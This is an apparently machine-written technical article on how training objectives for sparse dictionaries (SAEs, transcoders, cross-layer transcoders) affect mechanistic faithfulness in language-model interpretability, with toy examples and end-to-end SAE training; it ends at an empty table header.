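# Training objectives that push sparse dictionaries toward mechanistic faithfulness

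## Sparse dictionaries, replacement models and mechanistic faithfulness

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts compute its outputs. Researchers who study language models this way rely heavily on sparse dictionaries. A sparse dictionary is an auxiliary network that rewrites some of the model's internal numbers in terms of a few active features out of many thousands. A feature is one unit of the dictionary, and people can often name what it responds to, such as Polish surnames or semicolons in academic citations. They can rarely do this for the raw numbers. One kind of dictionary, the transcoder, can replace a layer of the model, so that researchers can study the substitute instead of the original.

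However, a substitute can match the original model's outputs while computing them differently. The usual training objective favours low error and few active features, neither of which measures how the dictionary computes its output. Researchers have therefore tried training dictionaries on the model's final output, adding an affine bypass (a linear map plus a constant) around the features, penalising differences between derivatives, and penalising dense connections between features. It is an open question whether these changes make the substitute compute more like the original or mainly improve its scores, and the answer depends on how similarity between computations is defined.

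### Inside a transformer layer

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector for each. This vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's starting embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. Within a layer, attention moves information between tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each token separately. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two steps roughly like this:

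$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \text{Attention}(x_{\text{pre}}, \text{earlier tokens}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

The MLP multiplies its input by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the width of the residual stream. The simplest such function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The numbers in the middle are the neurons. Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, has a residual stream 2,560 numbers wide and 10,240 neurons in each MLP layer. (Gemma and many other current models use a gated variant with two input matrices, but the outline is the same.)

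Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them difficult units to study. The common explanation, superposition, is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it must "smear" them across many neurons (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025, *Circuit Tracing*). Sparse dictionaries are meant to undo this smearing. Researchers now dispute how much neurons need it. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that a neuron's strongest activations are about as coherent as those of a transcoder feature, although its weaker ones are not.

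### The sparse autoencoder and the transcoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation vector $y$ and tries to rebuild it:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,y + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \|y - \hat{y}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. The matching row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the direction the feature reads from, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it writes to. The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error, which averaged over the data gives the mean squared error (MSE). The second term sums the activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between lower reconstruction error and fewer active features.

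A transcoder has the same architecture but a different job. Its input $x$ is what goes into an MLP layer, and its target is what comes out:

$$\text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TC}} = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

As Dunefsky and colleagues point out, the training target is the only difference between the two.

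Another way to get sparsity is a TopK dictionary, which keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. It needs no sparsity penalty, so the MSE is the whole loss. A JumpReLU dictionary instead zeroes every activation below a learned threshold. Ameisen and colleagues combined JumpReLU with a tanh-based penalty, which levels off, so a very strong activation is penalized little more than a moderate one. This penalty comes closer to counting the active features, which is what researchers care about.

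The count has its own name, L0: the average number of features active on a token. A dictionary that activates 40, 50 and 60 features on three tokens has an L0 of 50. For the Gemma 3 transcoders in their comparison, each with about 262,000 features, Shabalin and Piotrowski list values from 41 to 154. Reconstruction error usually appears as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum \|y - \hat{y}\|^2}{\sum \|y - \bar{y}\|^2}$$

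Here $y$ is the target, $\bar{y}$ is its mean, and the sums run over tokens. If the targets' squared distances from their mean sum to 10 and the dictionary's squared errors sum to 2, the FVU is 0.2. A dictionary that always outputs the mean scores 1, and a worse one scores above 1. In larger-scale work, Ameisen and colleagues reached a normalised error of about 11.5% at an L0 of 88 on an 18-layer research model, and 21.7% at an L0 of 235 on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

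### Replacement models and attribution graphs

To build a replacement model, researchers take out one or more of the original's MLP layers and put transcoders in their places. Attention carries on as before. Dunefsky and colleagues tested their transcoders one layer at a time, on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP at once, using a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A CLT feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one, so the estimate for layer $\ell$ sums over all the layers up to it:

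$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the feature activations at layer $\ell'$. Their loss adds up the squared errors at all layers, plus the sparsity penalty.

Replacing every MLP is a hard test because errors compound. Each transcoder receives an input that earlier transcoders have already distorted, unlike the inputs it was trained on. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model picked the same most likely next token as the original on about 50% of the test prompts. These prompts were relatively hard, since they included only cases where the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

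Two finer measures use the probabilities a model assigns, not just its most likely token. One is the CE loss increase, which is the rise in cross-entropy, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, once the dictionary is in place. It depends only on the probability each model gives to the correct token. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) reports an example from splitting up a model's weights instead of its activations. The small target model had a loss of 2.71, and a version that kept only the weight components with some importance for each token had a loss of 2.94. This increase of 0.23 means that the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token fell from about 6.7% to 5.3%.

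The KL divergence leaves the correct token out of it and compares the replacement's whole distribution $q$ with the original's distribution $p$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Suppose the original model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the replacement gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first token is correct, both models have the same loss, but the KL divergence is 0.42 because the probabilities of the other two tokens differ. KL is the better measure for anyone who wants to explain the original model, including its mistakes.

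Since a full replacement drifts so far from the original model, researchers correct it for each prompt they study. They add a constant error term at every layer, equal to the transcoders' error there, and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the resulting local replacement model matches the original exactly, but only on that prompt, because the error terms are specific to the input.

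An attribution graph is a diagram of the local replacement model at work. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the candidate next tokens. Its edges are direct, linear effects. With single-layer transcoders, and leaving aside the paths through attention heads, the edge from an earlier feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ on the same token is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \,(d_s \cdot e_t)$$

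where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, $d_s$ is the direction it writes to and $e_t$ is the direction $t$ reads from. An activation of 2 and a dot product of 0.5 contribute 1 to the input of $t$. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues found one path that runs from Michael Jordan features through basketball features to the word "basketball", and another that starts from "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general.

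The dot product in that formula does not depend on the prompt, so researchers can use it to infer what a feature responds to without looking at any text that activates it. Dunefsky and colleagues tried this on a feature in GPT-2 small. From its connections to features for semicolons, surnames, years and opening brackets, they guessed that it fires on semicolons in citations, then checked the text and found that they were right. This confirms what the transcoder's feature responds to, but does not establish that the MLP contains a corresponding unit.

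The same caution applies to every attribution graph. A graph describes the replacement model, so it explains the original model well only if the two work in the same way. Their exact match on the prompt is not evidence of this, because the error terms guarantee it whatever the features do. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat their graphs as hypotheses and test them by changing features inside the original model. Such tests are now more important because several groups use the method. An overview on the interpretability site Neuronpedia lists versions from participants in the Anthropic Fellows program, EleutherAI and Goodfire, with both single-layer and cross-layer transcoders.

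### Modelling representation and modelling computation

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), a short note published in August 2025, traces the problem to the move from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE models representation. Its features are a choice of coordinates for the activations, and if they are readable and add up to the right vector, they validly describe what the activations contain. The coordinates may be awkward for understanding what the model does next, but they will not mislead anyone.

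A transcoder models computation, so it has to meet a higher standard. It can have readable features and low error yet use a different algorithm from the model's. Olah compares this to sorting, where merge sort and bubble sort return the same list and nobody could tell from the list which one produced it. The difference matters because two mechanisms that agree on the training data may behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, where a trustworthy explanation would be most useful. Ameisen and colleagues had similarly argued a few months earlier that even a CLT with zero MSE on its training data might have learned a fundamentally different function.

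Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which a replacement reaches its outputs by the same mechanism as the component it replaces. Olah distinguishes it from simplicity, meaning whether a dictionary describes the right mechanism in the cleanest way. A dictionary can fail at simplicity by, for instance, approximating one smoothly varying quantity with many discrete features, which makes the model harder to understand. A failure of faithfulness is different because it makes the explanation wrong.

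Replacing the model one step at a time limits how far a transcoder's mechanism can differ from the original, because each transcoder has to predict the true state of the residual stream after a single nonlinearity of its own. If two sorting programs had to agree on the contents of memory after every step, they would probably have to be the same program. Olah regards this as a real constraint but not a guarantee, and gives a toy example, a transcoder for the absolute-value function, in which the mechanisms still differ. The constraint is looser for cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write past several layers at once. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes how they can turn a deep circuit into a sum of shallow ones. Olah asked readers to treat his note like preliminary thoughts at a lab meeting. That caution is fair for the experiments, but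 the distinction between representation and computation does not depend on them.

### Four levels of agreement

"The same mechanism" is hard to measure directly, and researchers have settled on different stand-ins. Ameisen and colleagues compare how the two models respond to perturbations. Braun and colleagues require that the components which seem not to matter on an input can be removed in any combination. It helps to separate four levels of agreement, each of which leaves something open that the next one addresses:

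- **Same outputs:** the replacement model makes the same predictions on ordinary data.
- **Same activations:** the residual stream at later layers also matches on ordinary data.
- **Same response:** when someone changes the input or an internal activation, by a little or a lot, both models change in the same way.
- **Same parts:** the units of the replacement correspond to units that the original uses.

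CE loss increase, KL divergence and the share of matching top predictions measure how well a dictionary preserves the model's outputs. MSE or FVU at downstream layers measures how well it preserves the activations there. A dictionary trained only on the model's final output can preserve that output while changing the activations in between. Accurate reconstruction and accurate prediction can also diverge without such training. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each MLP of Gemma 3 4B and corrected the result with a trained linear map. This replacement had a lower KL divergence than transcoders but a substantially higher FVU. Some of the detail that a transcoder reconstructs in a layer's output therefore makes little difference to the model's predictions.

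Neither kind of agreement implies the same response. Take a layer with two inputs, and a replacement for it:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \text{ReLU}(x_1)$$
$$g(x_1, x_2) = \text{ReLU}(x_2)$$

If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in ordinary text, $f$ and $g$ give the same outputs on it, so the FVU and KL divergence are both 0 and every later activation matches. But raising $x_1$ from 1 to 2 while holding $x_2$ at 1 doubles the original's output and leaves the replacement's unchanged. Further training on ordinary text would not expose this difference, because the two inputs never differ there.

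The Jacobian does expose it. This is the matrix of partial derivatives, which records how much each output changes for a small change in each input. At $(1, 1)$ the Jacobian of $f$ is $[1 \;\; 0]$ and that of $g$ is $[0 \;\; 1]$. Jacobian alignment treats each matrix as one long vector and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\langle J_{\text{MLP}}, J_{\text{TC}} \rangle_F}{\|J_{\text{MLP}}\|_F \, \|J_{\text{TC}}\|_F}$$

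The cosine is 0 for $f$ and $g$. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match, for a released transcoder on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. A cosine ignores overall size, so a replacement that responds in the right direction at half the strength would still score 1.

Jacobians only describe the effects of small changes. If a layer computes $\text{ReLU}(x)$ and its replacement computes $x$, and $x$ is always above zero on ordinary data, both derivatives equal 1 and the Jacobians align perfectly. But at $x = -1$ the layer outputs 0 and the replacement outputs −1. Testing larger changes requires experiments, and the results depend on how demanding the test is. Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the original model and the local replacement model in the same way and compared the effects. One layer later the cosine similarity was about 0.8, which they call reasonably similar,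 but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. Braun and colleagues used an optimiser to search for the most damaging way to switch off supposedly unimportant components of their decomposition. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 search steps and above 40 after 320. They doubt that complete robustness to such a search would even be desirable, so there is no obvious threshold for deciding that a replacement is faithful enough.

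Having the same parts is a stronger condition than agreeing on every input. Georg Lange, who worked on the study of unfaithful cross-layer circuits, gives the example of two models that have both learned to multiply any two numbers. One adds $x$ to itself $y$ times and the other uses the method taught in school. They agree on every input but contain different circuits. Sparsity and low error don't guarantee the same parts either. Braun and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a transcoder assigns a separate feature to every datapoint in its training set. It could then have an L0 of 1 and almost no error, but its features would correspond to nothing reusable in the model.

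It is easy to mistake evidence about a model's outputs for evidence about its internal parts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a study of language-model circuits at four model sizes, found no "extractive" circuits in its smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters. The replacement model for that size matched the original's top prediction on 98.7% of tokens, and the paper concludes that transcoder quality cannot explain the missing circuits. The high agreement makes a crude failure of the transcoders unlikely, but it measures only outputs, so it cannot establish whether the transcoders missed the parts of such a circuit.

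## How a loss for reconstruction and sparsity can favour the wrong mechanism

The usual training loss penalises reconstruction error and the number of active features. Two dictionaries with the same outputs and the same number of active features therefore get the same loss, even if only one of them computes those outputs the way the original model does. If the wrong mechanism reconstructs equally well with fewer active features than the right one, it gets the lower loss, and training moves towards it.

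The clearest demonstrations that a loss for reconstruction and sparsity can favour the wrong mechanism use two tiny networks whose mechanisms the researchers chose in advance. One network computes absolute values and the other evaluates a logical formula. Researchers can't observe this directly in a large language model because they don't know its true mechanisms.

### A feature that memorises one input

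The absolute-value model comes from Olah. It takes a vector and returns the absolute value of each entry, which two ReLU neurons per entry can do exactly:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

The first neuron handles positive entries and the second handles negative ones. Many entries in the training inputs are zero, and the rest are drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. A transcoder trained on these inputs learns neurons almost identical to the original's.

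Olah then added one special input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, which makes up a fixed share of the training data. With this repetition the transcoder learned a new feature, whose contribution to the output is

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(s\, p \cdot x - b)$$

where $s$ is a scale and $b$ a threshold. It fires on $p$ and writes $p$. Olah calls this a datapoint feature. The original network contains nothing like it, since it treats $p$ the same way as any other vector.

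The feature appears because it reduces the number of active features at $p$ without adding error there, and it rarely interferes elsewhere. The correct output at $p$ is $p$ itself. The original mechanism produces this with zero error using three active features, one for each of the first three entries. A datapoint feature with $s = 1$ and $b = 2$ also has zero error, but needs only one active feature. Since $p \cdot p = 3$, its activation at $p$ is 1 and it writes $(1, 1, 1, 0, \ldots)$. It is active only if the first three entries sum to more than 2. If each entry is non-zero a tenth of the time, that happens on about one ordinary input in 48,000.

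However, the three single-entry features must then be inactive at $p$, or the output there would be twice what it should be. Olah found that these features had rotated so that they no longer fire at $p$. For example, a feature that reads $x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_3$ is inactive at $p$ because the terms cancel, but on the input $(0.8, 0.6, 0, \ldots)$ its activation is 0.5 when it should be 0.8. The rotation reduces the number of active features on the repeated input but adds some error on ordinary inputs.

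This exchange helps explain the main result of Olah's experiments, that the product of repetition and sparsity pressure controls whether datapoint features form. Let $r$ be the share of training examples that equal $p$, and let $\lambda$ be the penalty for one active feature. Replacing three active features with one reduces the total penalty by $2\lambda r$ per training example on average. While $r$ is small, the extra error on ordinary inputs hardly depends on $r$, so the datapoint feature lowers the loss once $\lambda r$ is large enough. Halving $r$ therefore requires about twice the $\lambda$, and if either is zero, the penalty doesn't fall at all. Olah chose a repetition rate of 5% to make memorisation marginal, and a datapoint feature still appeared.

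The form of the penalty matters too. Olah used the tanh penalty, under which the saving is close to the full drop from three features to one. A penalty on the sum of activations, with every write direction at length 1, would charge 3 for the original mechanism and $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$ for the datapoint feature. That is still a saving, but a smaller one. In this case, the penalty that comes closer to counting features gives memorisation the larger advantage. (Olah found the sum-of-activations penalty worse in another way, because it led to duplicate features.)

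The datapoint feature gives the right answer at $p$ through the wrong mechanism. Lowering $x_1$ from 1 to 0.5 leaves the original's second and third outputs at 1, but reduces the datapoint feature's contribution to all three outputs to 0.5. The Jacobians at $p$ therefore differ, and penalising that difference largely removed the feature in this model. Olah also measured memorisation directly, by comparing how much a feature writes along $p$ with the most it writes along any one of the first three entries. This gives $\sqrt{3} - 1 \approx 0.73$ for the datapoint feature and 0 for a single-entry feature. He calls the measure crude, and it also requires knowing $p$ in advance.

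In a real transcoder, a feature that responds to one repeated text may be faithful, because language models probably memorise some texts and a faithful transcoder should have features for them. Low error and a low L0 can occur whether the language model memorised the text or only the transcoder did. Real text seldom repeats anything as often as one time in twenty, so the toy model does not show how common the problem is.

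### Two steps rewritten as one

A single-layer transcoder has to match the original after every layer, so it cannot merge two layers' work into one. A cross-layer transcoder can. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this on a network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The formula is true when $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. Each input is +1 or −1, and the researchers set the weights by hand. The first layer, layer 0, has four neurons:

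$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \qquad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1)$$
$$g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \qquad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

If $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, then $e = 1$. If $a = b$, both $e$ and $f$ are 0. Layer 1 has a single neuron that combines the results:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

It fires only when both pairs differ. The second step depends on the first, and the network stops working if someone cuts the connection between them.

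The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough sparsity pressure, it reconstructed both layers perfectly using eight features in layer 0 and none in layer 1. Four of the eight each activated on one of the four input combinations that make the formula true, and wrote the outputs of both layers at once. The other four handled the cases where one of the pairs matches. The CLT had replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table. Single-layer transcoders cannot write to later layers, and their layer-1 features read from $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the real neuron does.

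For the input $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, the original mechanism needs three active units ($e$, $g$ and $i$) and the lookup needs one, the same reduction as at Olah's repeated point. But on inputs that make the formula false, the CLT used two or three features, while the network has at most one active neuron. The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers standardised the activations before training, which turns an output of zero into a non-zero target. Still, the example is better evidence that a CLT can score perfectly while skipping a step than that skipping the step always reduces the number of active units.

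Lookup tables also grow quickly. To check that $n$ pairs all differ, a two-step network of this kind needs $2n + 1$ neurons, while a lookup needs one feature for each of the $2^n$ combinations that make the formula true. For ten pairs, the network needs 21 neurons and the lookup needs 1,024 features. The researchers acknowledge that such shortcuts may be infeasible in larger problems. Even where a complete table is too large, a wide dictionary could still hold the most common combinations.

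Merging layers is sometimes right, and it is the reason CLTs exist. Several successive layers may strengthen the same feature, acting like one large MLP, and a single CLT feature can then represent them all. Ameisen and colleagues found that the average path from the prompt to the output was 3.7 steps with single-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a CLT. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the single-layer version contained a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the CLT collapsed into layer 1. But the single-layer version also had Copenhagen features that activate a Denmark feature, after which the two concepts reinforce each other. The CLT's graph omits this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues write that the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful if the original model does work this way.

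The training loss does not test which of the two cases holds, but an intervention that cuts the interaction between layers can. If later layers only strengthen a feature, the behaviour should stay mostly intact. If a later layer transforms an intermediate result into something new, the behaviour should break, as it does in the XOR network.

### Why extra decoder vectors cost so little

A CLT feature has one decoder vector for each layer it writes to. Under TopK, which limits only the number of active features, writing to ten layers costs exactly as much as writing to one. JumpReLU CLTs do pay something, because the penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use includes the size of the decoder:

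$$\lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_i \tanh\!\left(c \cdot \|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\| \cdot a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

Here $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is a feature's decoder vectors joined into one vector. If the feature writes with length 1 to each of $n$ layers, the joined vector has length $\sqrt{n}$, not $n$. The tanh reduces the penalty further because it levels off.

With an activation of 1, decoder vectors of length 1, and $c = \lambda = 1$, a feature that writes to one layer has a penalty of $\tanh(1) \approx 0.76$. If it writes to four layers, the joined decoder vector has length 2 and the penalty is $\tanh(2) \approx 0.96$. Four separate features, each writing to its own layer, have a total penalty of about 3.05. Reaching three more layers therefore adds 0.20 with extra decoder vectors and 2.28 with extra features. If the model computes something new at each of those layers, a faithful description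 needs the separate features, but they add over ten times as much to the loss.

The CLT study suggests, as its most promising remedy, adding up the lengths of the separate decoder vectors, so that writing to four layers counts as 4 instead of 2. The researchers had not trained a CLT this way, but a reader of their online write-up had tried it on Qwen 3 models and saw little change in how features were spread across layers. The tanh may be part of the reason. It has almost levelled off already in the example above, so the penalty on the four-layer feature would rise only from 0.96 to 1.00. Applying the tanh to each layer's decoder vector separately would raise the penalty to 3.05 and remove the advantage of using one feature for several layers.

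They also suggest letting each feature write only to nearby layers. For an 80-layer model, a window of five layers would cut the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400, so training would also take much less compute. This would prevent long jumps, but a feature could still skip a step within its window. It would also split up features that really persist through many layers.

Some newer training methods reward writing ahead even more. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pools the features of all layers and keeps the highest-scoring ones for each token. A feature's score is its activation multiplied by the length of its joined decoder vector. If two features have the same activation and write to each layer they use with the same strength, one that writes to four layers scores twice as high as one that writes to a single layer, so the extra decoder vectors help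 it get selected.

### Signs of collapse in language models

If CLTs tend to move computation into early features, early layers should have more active features than they otherwise would. The XOR network paper tested this in GPT-2 small, using 10,000 features per layer and an L0 of about 12 to 15 per layer. In its CLT, the L0 of layer 0 was often more than three times that of later layers. Some layers might simply need more features than others, so the paper compared the CLT with single-layer transcoders, trained on the summed loss of all layers to match the CLT's training. Their L0 was similar across layers, which suggests that the imbalance comes from the CLT's ability to write to later layers.

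The same pattern does not appear everywhere. Zhuo and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base, with a budget of 360 active features per token. The number of active features peaked at 14.36 in layer 16, where reconstruction is hardest. A JumpReLU CLT peaked in the same layer. The first and last layers fit the collapse account better. Layer 3 had 13.8 active features, more than its low error would suggest. Layer 36 had only 0.90, and earlier features were partly reconstructing the outputs of the last layers. The comparison included only CLTs, with no single-layer control like the one for GPT-2, so it cannot establish how much of the imbalance comes from features writing to later layers.

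Letting features move between layers, instead of fixing ten per layer, also improved the CLT's scores. The average FVU fell from 27.64% to 27.07%, and the replacement score rose from 0.577 to 0.617. The replacement score is the share of influence on the predicted token that runs from the prompt through features without passing through an error term. Neuronpedia's overview reports that CLTs generally beat single-layer transcoders on this score, even at equal parameter counts. But influence through a feature that skips a step counts just as much as influence through a faithful chain, so a higher replacement score is not evidence against depth collapse.

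Attribution graphs on Gemma 2 2B are a second, weaker piece of evidence. Across several dozen prompts, the CLT study added up the positive contributions to the most likely next token, layer by layer. With single-layer transcoders, the total grew roughly evenly with depth, but with a CLT, nearly all of it came from layers 0 and 1. Different groups trained the two sets of dictionaries, which could account for part of the gap. A CLT that correctly merges repeated features would also shift credit to early layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski add that CLT features that write more to later layers tend to align less with the model's own neurons, though they describe their support for the collapse account as limited.

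The most detailed comparison uses the MIT software licence, where Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". With single-layer transcoders, the researchers found two groups of features that together produce this word. One promotes forms of "sell", and the other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. The second group is not specific to the licence, since it fired as expected on 11 of 20 other prompts that contained lists of verbs and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing it changed the prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers invented. They found no counterpart to this group in the CLT, where the "sell" features connected mainly to features in layers 0 and 1. Someone who looked only at the CLT would conclude that the model had memorised the licence and used no general grammar.

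The steering result is good evidence that the model has some general machinery for verb forms, which makes the CLT's account look incomplete. It does not settle which account is right for the licence itself. The researchers accept that the model may use a shallow lookup here, in which case the intermediate structure would be an artefact of the single-layer transcoders. The licence is also widely copied, and such repeated text could produce a datapoint feature in either kind of transcoder. The abstract of the version listed for ICML 2026 still describes the evidence from real models as preliminary.

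Arithmetic raises a similar question, even without cross-layer writing. Neuronpedia's overview describes transcoder graphs that perform addition with lookup features for particular combinations of numbers. Other researchers, however, have found evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them by trigonometry. The overview attributes this difference to training objectives that preserve information but not geometry. In Olah's terms, this may be a failure of simplicity more than of faithfulness.

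### Does the mechanism matter if the predictions are right?

Some readers of the CLT study doubted that the XOR example showed a real problem. One thought an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. This reader wanted to see inputs on which the CLT and the network give very different outputs, and suggested trying values other than +1 and −1. Another asked why a one-layer replacement was a problem if it computed the function correctly. Georg Lange agreed that a faithful replacement should also work on other data, but argued that this was not enough. The real circuit has two steps, he said, so a one-layer replacement could give the correct output on every input and still fail to show how the model solved the task.

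The XOR network is small enough to check this by hand. The following shortcut skips the second step and computes $i$ directly from the inputs, with one term for each combination that makes the formula true:

$$i' = \sum_{\pm,\pm} \text{ReLU}\big(\pm(a - b) \pm (c - d) - 3\big)$$

These weights differ from those the CLT learned but have the same one-step structure. As long as all four inputs lie between −1 and 1, $i'$ equals $i$, so testing fractional values in that range would not distinguish the shortcut from the network. The two can differ on larger inputs, such as $(1.5, -1.5, 0, 0)$, where the network gives 1 and the shortcut gives 0.

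Changing an internal activation exposes the error without any unusual input. Suppose the input is $(1, -1, 1, 1)$, so that $e = 1$, the other three intermediate values are 0, and the formula is false. Setting $g$ to 1 by hand changes the network's output from 0 to 1, but the shortcut's output stays at 0 because it does not depend on $g$. This error matters even to readers who care only about predictions, because people use attribution graphs to decide which internal features to suppress or strengthen.

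The reader who asked about one-layer replacements was also not persuaded by the licence example, because it might show only that one CLT had missed one feature. Lange replied that the CLT's omission of middle-layer features was the point, and that the sparsity loss encourages such omissions. The loss calculation and the GPT-2 control support his claim that the loss encourages them, but how often they change the explanation of a real behaviour remains unknown. The researchers said they were working on more case studies.

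## Training one dictionary on the model's output

The usual loss measures how well a dictionary reconstructs activations at its own layer, not how the reconstruction affects the rest of the model. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor et al., 2024) instead trains SAEs on the residual stream with a loss based on the model's predictions. Such a dictionary only describes a state, and the model's own frozen layers still do the computing. Faithfulness here therefore depends on whether those layers perform the same computation on the reconstructed state as on the original.

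### Why equal errors have unequal effects

Squared error weights every direction in the residual stream equally, but a model's predictions depend on some directions far more than on others. For example, one dictionary might reconstruct the activation vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ as $(0.5, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and another might reconstruct them as $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 0.5)$. Both have the same MSE and use one active feature per vector. If later layers read only the first coordinate, only the first dictionary's error can change the model's output. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that such pairs exist for a family of readouts, so MSE and L0 together cannot determine which information a dictionary keeps.

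Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, added random vectors to activations in language models and measured the change in next-token loss. The effect of a perturbation varied by up to three orders of magnitude depending on its direction, and its size only weakly predicted its effect.

For a small reconstruction error $\delta = \hat{h} - h$, the damage to the predictions has a simple form:

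$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top G\,\delta, \qquad G = J^\top\big(\text{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top\big)\,J$$

Here $p$ contains the model's next-token probabilities, and $J$ is the Jacobian of the logits (the scores that the model turns into probabilities) with respect to the activation $h$. The MSE has the same form, with the identity matrix in place of $G$. A dictionary trained on MSE therefore uses features to represent directions where $G$ is close to zero, which have almost no effect on the output. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) describes this as a mismatch between the training objective and the model's geometry, though it doesn't compute $G$ in its experiments.

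### Three losses

To train an end-to-end SAE, Braun and colleagues first run the original model on some text and record its next-token probabilities. They then run it again up to the chosen layer $\ell$, pass the residual stream vector $h$ through the SAE, and replace $h$ with the SAE's output $\hat{h}$. The remaining layers run as usual and produce a second set of probabilities. Training adjusts the SAE to bring the second set closer to the first, while keeping the model's weights fixed.

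They compared the usual SAE loss, here called the local loss, with two new ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}} = \|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \phi\,\|z\|_1$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} + \phi\,\|z\|_1$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e+ds}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} + \phi\,\|z\|_1 + \frac{\beta}{L - \ell}\sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L-1}\|h_k - \hat{h}_k\|_2^2$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, and $\phi$ replaces $\lambda$ as the weight of the sparsity penalty. In the third loss, $L$ is the number of layers, $h_k$ is the residual stream at a later layer $k$ in the original run, and $\hat{h}_k$ is the same vector in the run with the SAE.

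The local loss rewards an accurate copy of the activation and doesn't measure the effect on the model's predictions. The end-to-end loss rewards matching those predictions with few active features, and has no term for the activations at the SAE's own layer or any later layer. The version with downstream reconstruction adds a term, weighted by $\beta$, for matching the activations at later layers. Braun and colleagues still left out the SAE's own layer so that the SAE could drop information that nothing downstream uses.

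However, the downstream terms limit that freedom. Because layers only add to the residual stream, an error at layer 6 mostly remains at layer 7, whether or not it affects the output. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that these terms may push the SAE towards features that matter less for the predictions.

### Fewer features for the same predictions

The main experiments used GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers and a residual stream 768 numbers wide. Each SAE started with 46,080 features and trained on about 410 million tokens of web text. Braun and colleagues then picked three SAEs for layer 6 that damaged the predictions by similar amounts:

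| Training loss | L0 | Live features | CE loss increase | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
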